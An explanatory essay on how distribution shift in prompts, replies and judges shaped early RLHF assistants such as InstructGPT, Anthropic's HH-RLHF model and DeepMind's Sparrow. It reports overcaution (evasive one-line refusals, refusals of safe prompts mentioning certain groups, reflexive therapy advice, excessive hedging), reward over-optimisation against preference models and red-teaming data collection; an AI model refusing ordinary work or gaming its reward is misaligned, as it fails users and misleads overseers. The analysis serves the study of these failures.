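About 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, produced the judgments used to train InstructGPT. In screening them, OpenAI's researchers favoured candidates who agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement.

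A team of this size was normal. The 2023 review *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* found that most such projects used fewer than 100 people, overwhelmingly English speakers based in the United States. InstructGPT's team was more international. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35.

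Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. To save money, usually only one person ranked the answers to a prompt, so all the pairs for that prompt reflect one person's guess about what the user wanted.

To test whether InstructGPT had learned only its training labellers' preferences, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had contributed no training data and had not gone through the screening. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did. Its members agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons, against 72.6% for the training labellers, so agreement evidently did not depend on screening.

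The researchers also split the training labellers into five groups and trained preference models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The 2.8-point drop is small, and 69.6% is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other.

Some of the disagreement may come from labellers' own inconsistency rather than from differences in taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they picked the same side only 68.0% of the time. The sample is tiny, and the task was different because it concerned how a model should use what it remembers about someone. Still, if people are that inconsistent, two labellers with identical tastes would often disagree.

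These results rule out one kind of judge shift, in which the model suits only the labellers who trained it, but they are much weaker evidence about users. The second group of labellers came from the same two vendors and was also paid to judge prompts that other people had written. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for ten science fiction books to read next. The user knows which books they have already read and which they hated, while a labeller can only check whether the list looks sensible. Two labellers may well agree on the better list and both be wrong about what the user would choose. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what a labeller infers may differ from what the user meant, but they had no judgments from users to measure the difference.

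Datasets in which the same person asks and judges narrow this gap. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one, Community Alignment, whose 3,603 participants were also instructed to rely solely on their personal opinion. InstructGPT's labellers followed detailed guidelines, which changed. They prioritised helpfulness to the user when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because that was what the researchers really cared about. InstructGPT still won those evaluations, even though it had been trained towards a somewhat different standard.

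### Failures the researchers traced to the data

When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there were many theories, and that some experts believed eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model accepted the false premise because few training prompts contained one. If so, this is a clear case of prompt shift. The labelling guidelines for the final evaluation told labellers that a good answer to a question with a false premise should refute it, but a guideline of that kind can't teach a preference model much if labellers hardly ever see such questions.

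Excessive hedging seems to have originated instead in the instructions given to labellers, which would make it a case of judge shift. When the researchers asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved before giving the likely outcomes, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers had told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they think the preference model learned to score hedging highly in general. Reinforcement learning would then amplify the habit.

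Ouyang and colleagues believed that deliberately collecting prompts on which the model fails could greatly reduce both problems. The expected improvement on false premises follows from their explanation of that problem. More prompts would reduce hedging only if labellers also learned when to penalise it, since under the old instructions they might go on rewarding it. The researchers didn't test either explanation, for instance by adding false-premise prompts and training again.

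A third weakness doesn't fit the pattern. InstructGPT did worse when a request combined several constraints, such as asking for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, even though about 26% of the preference model's training prompts contained an explicit constraint. Prompts with several constraints may have been rarer, but the task may also have been too hard for the model.

### Code and other languages

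Programming questions and languages other than English were also rare in the training data, but InstructGPT handled them better than one might expect. It wrote a story in French about a time-travelling frog and explained, though not quite correctly, what a list in a short program was for. GPT-3 needed more careful prompting for both tasks. The researchers gave only selected examples and did not measure how well InstructGPT did on such tasks overall. They also noticed that it often replied in English to instructions in another language.

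Rare languages plausibly cause less trouble than rare false premises because GPT-3 had already learned French and some programming from its original training text. OpenAI describes the later training as unlocking existing abilities, using less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. A tendency to do what the user asks can carry over from English to French, but it doesn't help with the sock question, where a good answer has to challenge the request, and it may even make the answer worse.

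InstructGPT's generalization also had limits. On 35 non-English academic tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues found that a multilingual version of their model beat InstructGPT by 13.3 points, a wider margin than in English. Their model had the advantage of a multilingual base model and training tasks in many languages.

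## Anthropic's first assistant: crowdworkers' conversations and weekly retraining

InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged answers to other people's prompts. Anthropic had no public chatbot in early 2022, so it had no customers' prompts to train on. It paid people to talk to its model and choose between replies during the conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the project, which produced the HH-RLHF dataset. The 52-billion-parameter model is long obsolete, but the researchers measured how much distribution shift contributed to one of its problems.

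### How the crowdworkers produced the data

At each turn, a worker typed a message and chose one of two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to get the model to say something harmful and picked the more harmful reply.

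Most of the data came from workers in the United States on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers read these people's conversations and kept working with those who wrote well and on varied subjects, expecting good writers to also be good judges. Unlike OpenAI, they did not screen workers for agreement with the researchers' own choices. The group of regular workers later grew to about 30, around half of them from Upwork. A larger group of occasional workers mainly did red-teaming, so the two halves of the dataset came partly from different people.

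Anthropic let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. On about 320 comparisons, its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, well below the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues reported for summaries. The two groups may have had different preferences, but inconsistent choices also lower agreement, and Bai and colleagues suspect that these comparisons were unusually hard.

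The way workers treated false information is better evidence of judge shift. They were told that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. A worker paid by the task has little reason to check a link, and so can miss an error that a user who needs the page would notice immediately.

The preference model made a similar mistake in one test, where it strongly preferred a detailed but inaccurate account of US presidential elections to an admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues suggest response shift as a cause, because a researcher had written the bad answer and the preference model had learned only from answers written by models. But workers who rewarded polished answers without checking them could also have caused the error.

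The researchers divide the data into three tranches by the model that wrote the replies:

| Tranche | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The model before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection-sampled | The same model, showing the reply that a preference model scored highest, usually out of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained with RLHF, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

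The replies improved from one tranche to the next, but almost all the red-teaming data comes from the first tranche. The preference model therefore learned to judge replies to harmful requests almost entirely from the weakest model's replies.

For reinforcement learning, Anthropic reused the conversations with the final reply removed, which gave 137,000 prompts. The researchers added 369,000 more, nearly three quarters of the total, that a language model had written in imitation of good human prompts. The policy learned about equally fast from both kinds, but the model-written prompts could only add the kinds of variety that the crowdworkers' examples already suggested.

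### Why the assistant became evasive

Suppose a red-teamer asks for help robbing a bank, and one reply declines while the other offers a plan. The worker picks the plan as more harmful, and Anthropic records the refusal as the better answer. This comparison correctly trains the preference model to favor refusing. But the conversation continues from the plan, and the worker's next message asks about the getaway car. By the third turn the assistant has already been helping with the robbery, so both replies are likely to be bad, and the one recorded as better is then only the less harmful of the two.

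The helpfulness conversations moved in the opposite direction, since each continued from the better reply. After the first turn, the preference model could therefore learn what a very good answer looks like for an ordinary request, but not for a harmful one. A very good answer to a harmful request might explain the objection, respond to the user's arguments and try to talk them out of the plan. Bai and colleagues call this "hostage negotiation", and their data contained almost no examples of it.

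Reinforcement learning made the gap worse. "I can't answer that" beats most of the alternatives in the red-teaming data, and it is easy to learn because the policy only has to recognise a sensitive prompt, whereas being helpful takes many skills. In an early training run, the policy's harmlessness score climbed to the upper end of the range found in the preference data, while its helpfulness score stayed well inside the range. The policy had over-optimised harmlessness and was still not helpful enough. It gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

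More red-teaming data of the same kind would not have helped much, since a refusal already scored near the top. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also planned to have red-teamers choose the best reply instead of the worst. In an early trial of a similar task, some workers were confused by having to provoke bad behavior while rewarding good behavior, and made mistakes.

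Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, later read about 4,200 of the replies that the dataset marks as the more harmless of a pair. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were preferred because the alternative was worse. Each reply was read only once, but *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a separate attempt to clean the dataset, is consistent with these findings. It removed 903 of 2,307 red-teaming test pairs as toxic, compared with 18 of 2,341 pairs from the base helpfulness data.

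Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small, older language models on the dataset. The models refused about 0.1% of safe test prompts when trained on the helpfulness half alone, and between 16% and 34% when trained on both halves. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the figures include replies that apologise for not understanding. These replies still fail the user, and the training data contained many of them marked as the better choice.

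Refusals also depended on who the prompt mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming half of the dataset, and "old" and "young" more often in the helpfulness half. This looks like prompt shift. If a group's name appears mainly in attacks during training, a model can learn to treat the name as a sign of an attack, although most users who mention the group mean no harm. When the researchers removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms, refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for a second model. Refusals rose by about one percentage point for the third model, so prompt shift probably explains only part of the problem.

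Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes the assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. It mentions the instruction to pick the more harmful reply only as a possible further cause. On this account, the problem is judge shift, since a worker who is asked only about harm has no reason to prefer an explained refusal to a curt one.

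For the new paper's comparison tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Assistants trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data still scored higher on harmlessness than those trained only for helpfulness, but by a much smaller margin than in the first paper. Their harmlessness scores also fell later in training, probably because they were becoming more evasive. Their preference model still reflected the old standard, so further training moved them away from the new one. Anthropic had also switched to a different company's workers for these tests, which may account for some of the change.

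*Constitutional AI* replaced the human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgments based on written principles. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, but with too much training it picked up a new stock phrase, telling people who sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Because the method changed both the judge and the replies being compared, the result can't show which of the two had caused the earlier evasiveness.

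### Training on only one kind of conversation

Bai and colleagues measured how far the two goals conflict by training preference models on eleven mixtures of 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness data to all red-teaming data in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other.

An uninformed preference model would score about 50%. A model that scores lower must have learned something systematically wrong for the new prompts. Helpfulness data rewards replies that do what the user asks, which in a red-teaming conversation usually means the more harmful reply. Red-teaming data rewards backing away from the request, which is usually wrong when someone wants a recipe. Prompt shift is therefore worse here than in the worked example at the start, where the preference model was right 55% of the time on unfamiliar prompts. When the preference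 model is right less than 50% of the time, reinforcement learning on those prompts tends to make the policy worse.

Adding a little of the missing data improves accuracy substantially, at least for large models. Their average accuracy over the two tests rose steeply as the mixture moved away from either extreme, then levelled off. Smaller models were more sensitive to the proportions. When the researchers instead gave each red-teaming comparison ten times its normal weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% for the largest.

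Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model trained on both kinds of conversation may first classify the one it is scoring, then apply the matching standard. Larger models would be better at the classification. If so, the therapy advice may have started with the model misclassifying a complaint about a bad day because it resembled the sensitive prompts more than the ordinary ones. DeepMind's Sparrow, released later the same year, showed a similar tension between helpfulness and avoiding harm.

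### Weekly retraining

Bai and colleagues also tested how long a policy could train before the preference model's scores stopped being reliable. They split the comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained a policy against one preference model and used the other to score the same answers. The scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, which is a sign of over-optimisation. The two preference models share many errors because both halves of the data came from the same workers and the same language models, so the test probably understates the problem.

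The researchers blamed a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring replies. To fix this, they trained the best policy they could and used it to collect new comparisons from the crowdworkers. They added these to the old comparisons, trained a new preference model and a new policy from scratch, and repeated the process about once a week. They call this method iterated online RLHF. Since RLHF makes a policy's answers more alike, they deployed several versions at once to keep the replies varied.

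Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting online assistant to one trained only on the first two tranches, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore used identical settings to train two policies only for helpfulness, one on the 44,000 base comparisons and the other on the same total, with about 15,000 from each tranche. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

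This rules out the amount of data as the explanation and is good evidence that better replies make better preference data. It is weaker evidence for the weekly cycle itself, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which involves no retrained policy. The prompts also differed, since each policy trained on prompts from its own comparisons. Bai and colleagues add that the crowdworkers' work probably improved during the project, which would have made the later tranches better regardless of what wrote the replies.

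A later experiment with a fixed set of prompts found a smaller benefit. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025) reports training on 60,000 instructions, either all at once or in three rounds with fresh answers from the updated model. The three rounds gave a length-corrected win rate of 37.5%, compared with 35.9% for the single round, and the answers became much longer. A reward model scored the fresh answers, so the extra rounds added no new human judgment, whereas Anthropic's cycle added new human judgment each time, which may partly explain its clear gain.

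The final preference model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy on the base tranche, 70% on the rejection-sampled one and 67% on the online one. These figures come from one preference model tested on three sets of pairs, so they don't show that it got worse with retraining. Two good replies are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, for both people and models. The online tranche was also the smallest, so the preference model had less data to learn from. Whatever the cause, the preference model was least accurate on the replies most like the current policy's, which are the ones it has to score during reinforcement learning.

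Fresh comparisons also can't reward an answer that the policy never writes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes this kind of training as reshaping what a model already does, limited by what it produces. If a policy refuses every harmful request in one line, workers comparing its replies to those requests will see only one-line refusals. Anthropic's online phase offered a partial way around this, because workers from Upwork could rewrite one of the replies, and the dataset then recorded their version as better than the original. But these edits made up less than a tenth of the online data, none of which came from red-teaming.

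### Why the preference model predicted too large a gain

During the training of the online assistant, the preference model's scores rose faster than crowdworkers' actual preference for it. The researchers compared the two on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. One point of preference-model score equals about 174 Elo points. In an appendix, they split the discrepancy into parts by measuring the assistant's progress in four ways:

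| Measure | Conversations | Judge | Basis of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Held-out prompts | Preference model | Average score |
| Average score on live tests | Crowdworkers' live tests | Preference model | Average score |
| Choices on live tests | Crowdworkers' live tests | Preference model | Share of comparisons won |
| Actual preference | Crowdworkers' live tests | Crowdworkers | Share of comparisons won |

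Each measure differs from the one above it in a single respect, so the drop between them can be attributed to that difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant gains 500, 380, 370 and 250 Elo points on the four measures. The preference model would have overestimated the gain by 250 points. Of these, 120 would come from using different conversations, 10 from calculating the rating differently, and 120 from the preference model disagreeing with people about the same replies.

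In the real data, the change of conversations explained a significant part of the discrepancy. The researchers call the effect "surprisingly non-trivial", but they show it as curves and give no percentage. The method of calculation made little difference, though it might have mattered because scores add up in a way that preferences need not, as with InstructGPT's win rates. The rest of the discrepancy came from replies that the preference model rated differently from the crowdworkers, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense.

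The conversations differed because of how RLHF worked at the time. A held-out prompt was the opening of an existing conversation in which other models had written the assistant's earlier replies, and the policy added only one reply. In a live test, the two models under comparison wrote every reply, and the worker responded to those replies. If an assistant gives a vague answer on the first turn, the second turn begins with an irritated user, which may be rare in the held-out conversations. The policy itself partly causes this prompt shift, because its own earlier replies are in the prompt.

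*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) identifies the same mismatch in methods that train on conversation histories written by an older model, and proposes generating whole new conversations with the current policy at each round. Someone or something must then write the user's turns. Bai and colleagues had considered training on several turns, and noted that they would need a second model to write the human side. That model would introduce its own shift wherever it behaved differently from real users.

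The decomposition shows two possible causes of diminishing gains from training, and they need different remedies. More comparisons of the policy's replies would help with the preference model's errors, while more realistic prompts would address the mismatch in conversations. However, both sets of conversations came from crowdworkers, so the experiment measured the shift from training prompts to paid testers but not the further shift from paid testers to the public.

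### Detecting unfamiliar prompts

A developer who can't collect data on every kind of prompt may at least want to know when a prompt is unlike the training data. Bai and colleagues tried this by comparing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They took the activations from one layer for each helpfulness prompt, and calculated their average $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary and which of them vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new prompt with activations $x$ is

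$$d(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary prompts hardly vary. The researchers got better results by subtracting a second distance, calculated as if the activations varied independently. The difference measures how unusual the combination of activations is.

They then tested whether red-teaming prompts had larger values than helpfulness prompts, although the method had used no red-teaming data. The best result, from the middle layers of the largest model, was an AUROC of about 0.85, meaning that a random red-teaming prompt was rated more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. A different method, a simple classifier trained to separate ten harmful examples from the helpfulness prompts, raised the figure to 0.94. With this classifier, even the smallest model, which was several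 thousand times smaller, reached 0.86, slightly above the largest model's result without harmful examples.

An AUROC of 0.85 or even 0.94 would not be good enough for blocking prompts automatically. If the values for harmful and ordinary prompts follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 that catches 80% of harmful prompts also flags about 27% of ordinary ones. With an AUROC of 0.94, it flags about 9%. If 1% of traffic is harmful, even the 0.94 detector raises about eleven false alarms for every harmful prompt it catches.

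The distance measure is more promising for finding prompt shift. It needs no examples of the prompts it should detect, so a developer could run it on user traffic and send the most unusual prompts to labellers. Many of these would be harmless, such as a pasted lease or a question in Portuguese, but the preference model has little training on those too. The classifier with ten examples is less suitable because it is trained to recognise harmful prompts and may miss unusual harmless ones. The researchers tested both methods only on crowdworkers' prompts, so their performance on real traffic remained unknown.

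### New comparisons from the same people

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard mathematical form of online RLHF. In each round, the current policy writes two answers to a new prompt, and a judge picks one. The answers change from round to round, but the prompts always come from the same distribution and the judge's preferences stay fixed. In this form, online training can correct response shift but leaves prompt shift and judge shift unchanged.

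Prompts changed somewhat over the five weeks of Anthropic's online training, but not necessarily towards what the public would ask. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition, and thought that experienced workers might have drifted towards more esoteric conversations. They also sent regular workers ideas for new prompts, such as asking why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta. Such prompts would have helped the model handle false premises, which InstructGPT's training data had lacked, but this method still depended on a researcher thinking of the gap.

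In a side experiment, the researchers hired professional writers to compose exemplary conversations, then had crowdworkers compare the writers' final replies with the assistants'. Crowdworkers preferred the replies of the assistant trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness to the writers' 56% of the time, and those of the assistant trained only for helpfulness 51%. In the crowdworkers' own conversations, the helpfulness-only assistant had been the more helpful of the two. Bai and colleagues presume that the order changed because the writers' prompts were different. The gap is small, but a developer could have chosen either assistant depending on whose prompts were used to compare them.

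The dataset also contained hardly any programming, because Anthropic never asked the crowdworkers to test it and most of them probably lacked the expertise. RLHF still slightly improved the larger models' scores on a coding benchmark, so some of the training transferred to code. But coding has since become a major use of Claude, and another five weeks with the same workers would have added few comparisons of code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes current production systems as repeatedly updating their evaluation prompts and safety policies as well as their preference data.

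As with InstructGPT, the training data and the main ratings also came from the same pool of workers, so a habit of the model's that only those workers liked would have counted as an improvement in both training and evaluation. Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 19 were white and none was over 54.

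## Sparrow: adding rule rewards and red-team prompts to preference training

In Anthropic's dataset, hostile prompts always came with judgments about harm, and ordinary prompts with judgments about helpfulness. A change in the assistant could therefore come from what people asked it or from what they rewarded. For Sparrow, DeepMind added both prompts meant to provoke rule-breaking and a reward for following written rules. It could then compare agents trained with either addition alone or with both, which makes the effects of prompts and rewards easier to separate.

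DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) calls Sparrow a research model and a proof of concept. The researchers built it from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Sparrow could search Google before replying and display its answer with the passage it found.

### Two kinds of human judgment

Paid participants supplied about 73,000 preference comparisons. For each one, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the reply they liked best from several options. Only some replies came with a passage from the web, so a model trained on these choices could also learn when an answer needs evidence.

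Participants also rated whether a reply was plausible and whether the passage supported it. Unlike Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had often rewarded broken links, they could see the relevant text. According to *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary of the research, participants judged 78% of Sparrow's answers plausible and supported, compared with 61% for Chinchilla without the extra training. These ratings still don't test whether an answer is true, because a participant can see that a passage supports an answer without knowing whether the passage is right.

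The other dataset consisted of 14,576 dialogues rated against 23 rules. A participant received a rule, tried to make the agent break it, and judged whether it had. Some rules addressed harm, for example by banning threats or hateful insults. Others required the agent to stay on topic, not express opinions and not pretend to be human. DeepMind based the rules on earlier studies of harmful language and on experts' advice, and described them as preliminary.

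Raters applying a rule can mark two harmful replies as violations, whereas in Anthropic's red-teaming comparisons they had to choose one as better. But a yes-or-no rating doesn't distinguish a curt refusal from one that explains the objection and offers something useful, since neither breaks a rule against helping criminals. Any reward for the better refusal has to come from the preference data or another rule.

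The researchers trained two further copies of Chinchilla on the two sets of data. One was a standard preference model. The other, the rule model, took a dialogue and the text of a rule as input and estimated the probability that the agent had broken that rule. Because a single model covered all 23 rules, what it learned about insults could help it recognise hateful remarks. This mattered because there was little data for each rule. If each dialogue had tested one rule and the dialogues had been split evenly, there would have been about 630 per rule.

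DeepMind kept collecting data as Sparrow changed, so newer judgments covered newer versions of the agent. Like Anthropic's weekly retraining, this reduced response shift but not prompt shift.

### The reward formula

During reinforcement learning, a reply $s$ to a conversation $c$ earned

$$R(s\mid c)=\hat r_{\text{pref}}(s\mid c)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat r_{\text{rule},i}(s\mid c)-\lambda T-\gamma\,\mathbf{1}[\text{invalid format}].$$

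The first term is the preference score, and the second is the average of the scores for the $n$ rules, where a higher score means better compliance. The last two terms are penalties, one that grows with the reply's length $T$ in tokens and one that subtracts a fixed amount if the reply is in the wrong format. The length penalty counteracts a preference model's tendency to score long answers higher.

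The hats mark scores that the researchers whitened by subtracting each score's recent average and dividing by its recent standard deviation. Each score then had an average of zero and a standard deviation of one over recent replies.

Without whitening, the scores would be on incompatible scales. A preference score has no natural unit and may range over several points, whereas a probability can't vary by more than one. Suppose preference scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the estimated probability of complying with one rule has a standard deviation of 0.1. Whitening both raises that rule's influence relative to the preference score by a factor of twenty. The developer no longer has to set the weight by trial and error, but the weight now depends on how much the scores vary, and therefore on the prompts.

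### Where the training prompts came from

The conversations that Sparrow had to continue came from four sources:

| Source | Who wrote the user's words |
|---|---|
| ELI5 questions | Members of Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum |
| Human dialogues | Paid participants, some chatting freely and others trying to break a rule |
| Red-team questions | Chinchilla, instructed to write hostile questions |
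| Self-play | Sparrow, taking the user's part |

ELI5 is the only source whose questions came from people who wanted to know the answers. However, they were asking other people on a forum for simple explanations of things like why the sky is blue. Few such questions would lead an assistant to insult someone or claim to have a body.

The researchers cut the human dialogues off at random points so that Sparrow could learn to reply mid-conversation as well as at the start. The red-team questions cheaply supplemented the participants' attacks. Like Anthropic's model-written prompts, they were limited in variety, because they included only attacks that Chinchilla could write when prompted.

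In self-play, Sparrow wrote both its own replies and the user's next messages, and the growing conversation supplied new prompts for training. Self-play reduces the mismatch that Bai and colleagues had found between stored and live conversations. Its weakness is that the simulated user is a language model trained to be a pleasant conversational partner, which may rarely type "10 more", paste in half an email, or show impatience after a vague answer.

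### Changing the prompts and the rewards separately

The researchers ran an ablation to find out what the rule rewards and the red-team prompts each contributed. They compared an agent trained with only the preference reward to agents trained with the rule rewards added, the red-team prompts added, or both. Each addition reduced rule-breaking, and the combination reduced it most.

The rule reward helps because it penalises violations that the preference score doesn't reliably penalise. For example, a participant choosing the most enjoyable reply may like an agent that claims to have loved the same film, although the rules forbid it to pretend to be human. On ELI5 questions, however, there are few violations to penalise. If every reply to a question about tides complies with the rule against threats, they all get the same rule score, so that score doesn't train the policy to favour one reply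 over another.

Red-team prompts make the policy produce the replies that need correcting. They can help even without a rule reward, because people generally dislike being insulted or threatened, and a preference model can learn this. The preference score is a much less reliable measure of whether a reply follows a rule such as the one against expressing opinions. Without a rule reward, training on hostile prompts might therefore reinforce breaking that rule in ways that people like.

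When training uses both red-team prompts and rule rewards, the policy often sees prompts that try to make it break a rule, and it receives a lower score when it does. This explains why the effects add up. With rule rewards alone, the penalty seldom applies, and with red-team prompts alone, there are many opportunities for correction but no reliable penalty.

The ablation is good evidence that changing training prompts can change behavior even when the reward stays the same. It is weaker evidence about the best mix of prompts, because adding red-team prompts also reduced the share of training spent on ordinary questions. The rule model was also trained on paid participants' attacks, so the hostile conversations in training resembled attacks that people had already judged. It might have been worse at recognising attacks from the public.

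The headline results come from a different comparison, between the finished Sparrow and a baseline of Chinchilla with a written introduction telling it how to behave. Participants trying to make the model break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations with Sparrow and 20% with the baseline. (DeepMind's announcement rounds the ratio up to "roughly 3x".) Unlike the baseline, Sparrow also wrote several candidate replies and used its two reward models to choose between them, so the drop from 20% to 8% includes more than the effects of rule rewards and red-team prompts.

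### How the prompt mix sets the cost of breaking a rule

Because of the whitening, the mix of prompts also changes how much each violation costs. A simplified example shows how. Suppose the rule model gives 1 to a reply that complies and 0 to one that doesn't, and a fraction $p$ of recent replies break the rule. The standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. After whitening, the difference between complying and not complying is

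$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

If half of the replies break the rule, one violation costs 2 standard deviations. If 1% do, it costs about 10.

Now suppose that prompts targeting the rule lead to a violation half the time, and other prompts never do. The share of prompts that target the rule then determines the cost:

| Prompts that target the rule | Replies that break it | Cost of one violation | Cost after averaging over 23 rules |
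|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 10% | 3.3 | 0.14 |
| 2% | 1% | 10 | 0.44 |

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from DeepMind's research. Sparrow's rule scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, and its penalties for length and format also affected the choice of reply.

Even so, the example shows how a developer could accidentally change an agent's behavior. Suppose a rule forbids medical advice and a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. The preference model scores a direct answer 0.3 standard deviations higher than a refusal. If 20% of prompts target the rule, breaking it lowers the reward by 0.14, so the direct answer earns more. If the developer adds enough ordinary prompts to bring that share down to 2%, without changing the rule, the participants' judgments or either reward model, the penalty rises to 0.44 and the refusal earns more.

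The penalty for each violation also changes during training, tripling as violations fall from 10% to 1% of replies. This could either help remove the last few violations or make the policy increasingly likely to avoid borderline questions.

A rarely broken rule has less influence overall, despite its larger penalty. Two replies chosen at random will differ on a rule 50% of the time if half of all replies break it, but only about 2% of the time if 1% do. The rarely broken rule therefore provides about 1/25 as many contrasts to learn from, each with five times the weight, so its total effect is about a fifth as large. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a corresponding result for GRPO, a widely used training method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them. With right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update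 for a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores in its group.

GRPO calculates the standard deviation separately for each prompt, while Sparrow calculated it from recent replies to many different prompts. Adding a thousand questions about tides to GRPO training would not change the penalty for giving medical advice on a prompt about medicines. The developer would still need prompts that sometimes elicit a violation. If 1% of answers to a prompt break a rule, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no violation, and those groups provide no training signal about that rule. If half the answers break it, fewer than 1% of groups provide no signal.

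Sparrow scaled each reward before adding them up, a practice that has since reappeared in work on GRPO. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), developers usually add the rewards first and then scale the total. When two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards and one answer fails both tests, the usual method gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one test or both. Scaling each reward separately preserves the difference, and it produced better results than scaling the total on tasks such as using software tools and solving maths problems.

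Liu and colleagues also found that explicit weights don't always make a policy follow the developer's priorities. When one reward is much easier to earn than another, the policy may concentrate on the easy one even if it has a lower weight. Their remedy is to give the easy reward only when the answer also reaches a threshold on the harder one. For an assistant like Sparrow, refusing is often an easy way to comply with a rule, while giving a helpful answer within the rules is hard. A developer might therefore reward compliance only in answers that are also helpful enough. *GDPO* didn't test this on conversations, and the threshold would cause problems on prompts where a refusal is the best reply.

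Whitening can also magnify noise when almost every reply complies. Suppose the rule model gives all recent replies a compliance probability between 97% and 99%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A one-point difference, which may reflect only wording, then counts as two standard deviations. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO has this effect when scores are tightly clustered. Leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers with a reward model trained on preferences, but made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. A learned rule model is closer to the preference-trained reward model, particularly for a rule with few labelled violations.

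### Where the rules failed

Sparrow did less well on rules for which the researchers had collected little data. The rule model was trained on few examples of violations of these rules, so it was more likely to miss them. More hostile prompts alone wouldn't solve this problem, because the policy could learn to avoid the resulting violations only if the rule model detected them.

Another source of failure was that the participants who compared replies had never seen the rules, so they could prefer a reply that another participant would have marked as a violation. If a user asks Sparrow what it thinks of a politician, someone comparing replies may prefer a frank opinion to "I don't have opinions", while someone checking the rules has to reject the opinion. This is a form of judge shift within a single project, since the two sets of judgments are based on different standards and the reward formula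 adds the results together.

The formula tends to favour the preference score when it conflicts with the rules, because the preference score gets full weight and each rule gets only a twenty-third of that if all 23 are included. If the rule scores vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.21, compared with 1 for the preference score. A hateful insult may still lower the total score considerably, because it can break several rules and incur a penalty for each. A friendly claim to have enjoyed a film breaks perhaps one rule, and a high preference score for its friendliness can easily outweigh that penalty.

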